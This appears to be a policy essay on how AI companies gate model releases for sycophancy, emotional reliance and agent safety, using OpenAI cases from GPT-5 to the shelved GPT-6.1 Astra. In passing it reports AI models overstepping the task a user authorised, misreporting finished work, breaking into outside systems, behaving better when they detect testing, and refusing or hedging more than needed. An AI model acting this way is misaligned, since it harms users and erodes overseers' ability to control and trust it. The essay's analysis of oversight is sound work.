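The simplest gate is a fixed limit, such as "no more than 2% bad replies on our set of delusion conversations". Outsiders can check it, and it suits behaviours such as assisting self-harm and validating delusions, for which good test sets exist. However, someone has to choose the limit, and if the test set is small, whether a model passes depends partly on chance.

Suppose the set has 300 conversations and a model may fail six, or 2%. A model that gives bad replies 3% of the time would pass about one time in five. If the company tried three times, making small changes each time, at least one version would pass about half the time. If the company instead required 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, it could allow only one failure in 300, and it would block a model with a true rate of 1% about four times in five. With 3,000 conversations both mistakes would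 be rare, but collecting that many realistic ones is a lot of work.

The company could instead require that a new model be no worse than the current one. This requirement is attractive for emotional reliance because nobody has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Its main weakness is that it treats the current model as good enough, even if that model is as sycophantic as GG was.

The EU code contains a version of this rule with the same weakness. A company can do less work on a model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model". A model already on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company understands it well and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

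A rule against any worsening can also block good updates by chance. If a company checks ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an update that worsens none of them still has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Allowing a small margin on each measure would help, but small declines could then add up. The rule can also block real improvements, such as GPT-5-mini's better recognition of crises.

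An expert veto, like the one Mowshowitz proposed, needs no measurement, so experts can use it to block a release over a fault nobody has named. However, they notice only what shows up while they are using the model. An afternoon of testing may reveal that a model is too eager to please, but not whether the tester would depend on it after three months.

A veto would also give testers unusual power, since even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks one. OpenAI states that the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. Tone testers with a binding veto would therefore have more formal power over a chatbot's tone than OpenAI's safety advisers have over pandemic risks. That may be an argument for strengthening the advisers, but it suggests that OpenAI would be reluctant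 to give testers a veto.

The fourth form is a presumption against launch. If a test result or an expert raises a serious warning, the company does not release the model unless a named person overrides the warning and records why. The EU code has a similar rule for systemic risks: before release, the developer must send regulators a detailed justification for accepting the risks, explain how it made the decision, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Google's framework is vaguer about who decides, leaving approval to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

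A presumption against release is the best fit for vague warnings like the one about HH, because it gives them weight but still allows a launch if there is a strong enough reason. This makes it closer to a weighted tradeoff, not a hard gate. Doubt counts against the launch, and somebody has to sign for the decision.

Its weakness is that reasons are easy to write. In April 2025 a manager could have written, truthfully or nearly so, that HH had passed its safety tests, that users preferred it, and that the testers could not say exactly what was wrong. HH would still have been released, though if OpenAI had published those reasons, the public would at least have had a chance of learning who decided and why.

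A company could make warnings harder to override by ruling out some reasons in advance. If a warning is about flattery, high ratings and more frequent visits should not count as reasons to override it, because flattery produces both. Under this rule, the manager would have needed other evidence that HH was safe to release, such as a comparison of how HH and GG answered people with bad ideas.

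## Whether gates hold under pressure and what they cost

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. It then released at least three models that did worse than their predecessors on some of its own safety tests. In September 2026 it cancelled a launch because of a behaviour problem other than flattery.

### Launches that went ahead

The first of the three was GPT-5, in August 2025. OpenAI tested its main model on difficult conversations resembling real ones, and it produced forbidden content significantly more often than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI disclosed both declines in the system card. It explained that it was not more worried because its existing o4-mini model did about as badly on hate speech, and because staff who read the sexual replies judged that they broke the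 rules but were of low severity. OpenAI promised to work on both.

GPT-5 did better in other areas. It gave less help with illegal activities, its rate of factual errors was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and it flattered people much less. OpenAI's May promise covered hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, so OpenAI arguably kept it with GPT-5. But tests for forbidden content could block a launch even before HH, and OpenAI accepted significant declines on two of them. It apparently thought the declines were minor and could be fixed later, so it weighed them as part of a tradeoff instead of letting them block the launch.

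On 27 October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. In November, it called the tests part of its "pre-deployment safety review", so somebody presumably looks at the results before a release. But in the October announcement, OpenAI set no minimum score and did not say that a bad result would stop a launch, so the tests may not work as a gate.

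GPT-5.1 came out within weeks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version of GPT-5, though still better than the August version. Both GPT-5.1 models also did slightly worse than their predecessors on emotional reliance, according to OwnYourAI's copy of the system card. A slight decline on the new tests therefore does not block a launch, although a large one might.

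GPT-5.1 also gave ChatGPT a warmer default personality. If warmth and emotional reliance go together, one would expect a slightly worse score on the reliance test, but the change could also be chance. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they know so little about the tests. Willison, the programmer who had criticised the HH launch, complained that the card gave "vanishingly little detail" beyond category names such as "mental health".

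In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant with lower safety scores on graphic violence and violent wrongdoing, declines it considered statistically weak. It had also found no increase in bad replies about self-harm during live experiments. The company said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why its offline and online results differed.

With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3, as with HH, OpenAI's live results looked better than some of its other evidence. But this time OpenAI had graded real conversations for the harm itself, whereas the HH test had measured popularity. Relying partly on those grades was reasonable, since OpenAI's hard prompts later turned out to be little better than chance at predicting whether a behaviour would become more common after release. But crises are rare, and OpenAI acknowledged that its live measurements for GPT-5.1 had wide margins of error, so it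 could easily have missed a real increase in harm.

OpenAI's models got safer after HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. An MIT lab found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but said it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI has less commercial reason to fix this than the other problems, because people who feel addicted keep using its chatbot.

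### Pressure to win users back

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

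A company can meet a goal like that by making its product more useful, but flattery also brings people back. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. An update like HH would also have counted as progress toward the 5%. If an update had persuaded lonely users to spend the evening with friends, it might have counted against the goal.

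The goal also had a number and a deadline, but OpenAI published no pass mark for the emotional reliance test it announced the same month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that the goal changed any release decision, so it is evidence that OpenAI faced pressure, but not that it broke a promise.

In early December Altman raised the alert to "code red", the company's highest level. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant so that staff could improve ChatGPT. One priority was to make the chatbot feel more tailored to each user.

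Altman's memo also referred to "user signals". In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the term refers to users' choices between pairs of answers, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". It was a large part of why people liked the model so much, but early versions that relied heavily on it did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

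A mention in a memo does not show that OpenAI went back to training heavily on user approval. If OpenAI did, the detail about science and reasoning would matter for release decisions. A company that blocks a model for flattery may give up technical gains, as OpenAI would have if it had withdrawn GG. But if most of a model's advantage comes from LUPO, blocking the model mainly deprives users of a personality they would have liked.

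### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that OpenAI will hold back a finished model over its behaviour is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed on 28 September 2026 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

In separate evaluations, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within the task the user had authorised and at accurately reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less likely than earlier models to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the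 plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes both changes.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more work but also oversteps more often. OpenAI can look for a good balance during training and still apply a hard gate by refusing to release a model that oversteps too much.

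GPT-5's scores had also declined on two tests, but OpenAI released it. The most likely difference between the cases is severity. GPT-5's worse replies were text that OpenAI considered fairly mild or no worse than an existing model's, whereas an agent that exceeds its instructions can delete files or break into a system. If so, OpenAI responds to a decline by judging how serious it is, and it has not published the standard it uses.

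The cancellation is weaker evidence about flattery, where safety and commercial interest conflict because the harmful version wins the A/B test. They align when an agent does something it wasn't asked to do. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder and finds that it has emailed a client will complain, and a business may stop paying for it. GPT-6.1 Astra's other fault, deception, is partly rewarded by users, since a user may be delighted to hear that a job is done until he discovers that it isn't.

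OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, another of its models had got into an Australian health database, and Altman had just joined other executives in calling for slower development. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and cancelling an update is easier when customers already have a strong model that is only a few weeks old and aren't pressing for a new one.

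OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 is closer to a decision about rewarded harm, although it removed an old model rather than blocking a new one. OpenAI publicly cited low usage, but the Wall Street Journal reported that officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. By then so few people chose GPT-4o that OpenAI had much less to lose by removing it than in August 2025, when protests made the company bring it back.

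### New gates for more dangerous models

OpenAI has used hard gates for catastrophic risks. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra 27 days later with stronger protections.

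In that decision, OpenAI counted uncertainty against the model. It acted before it knew how dangerous Astra was, whereas in April 2025 it had launched HH because the testers could not prove their case.

OpenAI also introduced what it calls "blocking" alignment evaluations, which Astra models must pass before employees can use them internally. After an initial period of restricted use, the models become more widely available as coding agents. By November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to reach the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

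These evaluations mainly test whether agents cross security boundaries or exceed their instructions. A chatbot could respect every such boundary and still tell the student that his neighbours' number plates contain messages. OpenAI does test GPT-6 Astra for emotional reliance among users under 18, but the model did better than its predecessor, so the result doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if it had done worse.

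Gates also catch only the faults that their tests look for. In July 2026, a few OpenAI employees were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

OpenAI concluded that the trial supported iterative deployment, and it probably did for this kind of fault, because employees could notice the model's unwanted actions. A trial among employees would be much less likely to reveal emotional reliance, which develops slowly and mostly in people who are lonelier than the typical employee.

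### Delay and lost benefits

Safety work can delay research and use a lot of computing power. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

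A gate on flattery would cost much less than that, since it needs neither isolated computers nor constant surveillance of agents. Grading a few thousand chat replies is cheap. The main burden comes when a model fails and engineers have to investigate or retrain it while users wait.

Delaying a good update loses more value the longer the delay lasts. In the earlier example, a good update was worth 1 point and a harmful one −5, so holding an update back made sense if testers' objections were right more than one time in six. That calculation assumed a blocked update would never be released. Suppose the company instead investigates for three weeks and then releases the update if it is harmless. GPT-4o's major updates came about ten weeks apart, so the delay would remove roughly three-tenths of a good update's value.

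If *p* is the chance that the testers are right, launching at once is worth (1 − *p*) − 5*p*, while waiting is worth 0.7 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.057, so a three-week hold is worthwhile if the testers are right more than about one time in 18. This assumes that three weeks is long enough to find out whether they are right, and that a harmful update would do all its damage before anyone withdrew it. A company that can roll back an update very quickly would have less reason to wait.

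Users lose more when a company blocks a model permanently than when it only delays one. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, users missed its improvements at finishing difficult tasks, although they may get some of them later because OpenAI plans to keep refining the underlying model. People outside the company cannot try the model, so they cannot tell how much users lost. The harm that the decision prevented is just as hard to measure.

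A cautious company may also lose customers to a less cautious one. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, the months after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. But Jacobs links Gemini's growth to features such as a popular image generator, and some users complained that GPT-5 got simple maths and geography wrong. Turley's memo shows that he thought the safer model was putting people off, but not how many left because of its tone.

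If people did leave for a more flattering rival, a gate at one company would protect fewer of them than one would expect from its test scores. This is a reason to apply the same rule to every company, an argument OpenAI has made about more dangerous models.

### Colder or more cautious answers

Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations showed no significant loss of empathy. The users who found GPT-5 cold may have noticed something that did not show up in those conversations, or they may have experienced less flattery as less warmth.

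Either way, a gate did not cause the change. OpenAI reduced GPT-5's flattery through training, which it could also have done under a weighted tradeoff. A strict limit might make a company even more cautious with every lonely user, but neither the complaints nor the empathy scores can show how large that effect would be.

There is better evidence that chatbots have been too cautious. In its *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI advertised the model as having fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, which amounts to admitting that earlier models had too many. Again, this doesn't show that a release gate was responsible, because training models to refuse risky requests can also make them too cautious.

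A model can become safer without becoming more cautious with everyone. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgemental warnings. But that result covers requests for information or help. It is harder to say what the equivalent of an unnecessary refusal would be for someone who wants comfort.

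A company that blocks releases over safety failures should also measure excessive caution. Otherwise, the easiest way for a model to pass a test for emotional reliance may be to tell everyone who mentions feeling sad to see a therapist.

### Training to pass the test

A team whose model fails a gate has an incentive to train it until it passes. That is fine if the training fixes the fault, but it may only teach the model to handle conversations like those in the test.

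OpenAI's figures from October 2025 show how hard it is to tell the difference. OpenAI used automated tests to compare the new version of GPT-5 with the August version, and asked clinicians to compare the new version with GPT-4o.

| Subject of the conversations | Fall in bad replies on the automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in bad replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
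|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | about 90% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 95% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | about 60% | 52% |

The two measures nearly agree on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for some time. They differ greatly on the other two subjects, for which OpenAI created tests at the time of that launch. The results would look like this if OpenAI had trained the model specifically to do well on the new tests.

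These figures do not prove gaming, because a test built from an older model's failures makes almost any new model look better. The clinicians also used a different model for comparison. The figures are still a reason to have independent experts check a test before anyone relies on it for a gate.

GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it, and may behave better in OpenAI's alignment tests than elsewhere. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

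One precaution is to keep some test material out of training. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to users trying to get around its safety rules, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A company could test for flattery in the same way, using conversations that outside clinicians write and its training team never sees. It would have to replace the conversations regularly, because each failed launch gives the team another clue about what is in the test.

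A strict gate could also discourage openness. OpenAI published the declines in GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 when they did not block a launch. If every published decline blocked one, staff would have a reason to drop a test, change its grader or decide that the result was noise. Outsiders would struggle to notice because, as OpenAI already warns, changes in its methods make scores from different system cards hard to compare. A fixed set of tests run by someone outside the company would reduce that temptation.

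### Enforcement from outside

OpenAI said that its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies were equally careful. In late 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set capability level. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play.

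Their proposal would not have caught HH, because it would measure capability largely by how well a model predicts text, and the problem with HH was its personality. The California and EU laws that OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy are also mostly about severe risks from the most capable models.

California's governor signed a separate law for companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025. To run such a service, operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users at risk to crisis services. The law does not set a maximum rate of flattery or emotional reliance for releasing a new model. The attorneys general asked for tests before release in their letter, but the letter was not a law.

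Families and states have sued OpenAI. Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, so lawsuits cannot replace a check before launch, but the prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful about its next launch. In early 2026 a California judge decided to combine 13 suits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed somebody else. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits had pushed OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI was concerned internally about the model's harms.

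Lawsuits also give managers a reason to take testers' warnings seriously, even when the warnings are vague and the testers have no formal veto. If testers object in writing and the company launches anyway, a plaintiff can use their objection to argue that the company knew about the danger. The same risk gives managers a reason to discourage testers from writing warnings down, so a company that wants its testers to be candid would have to require a written verdict on every model, including models they approve of.
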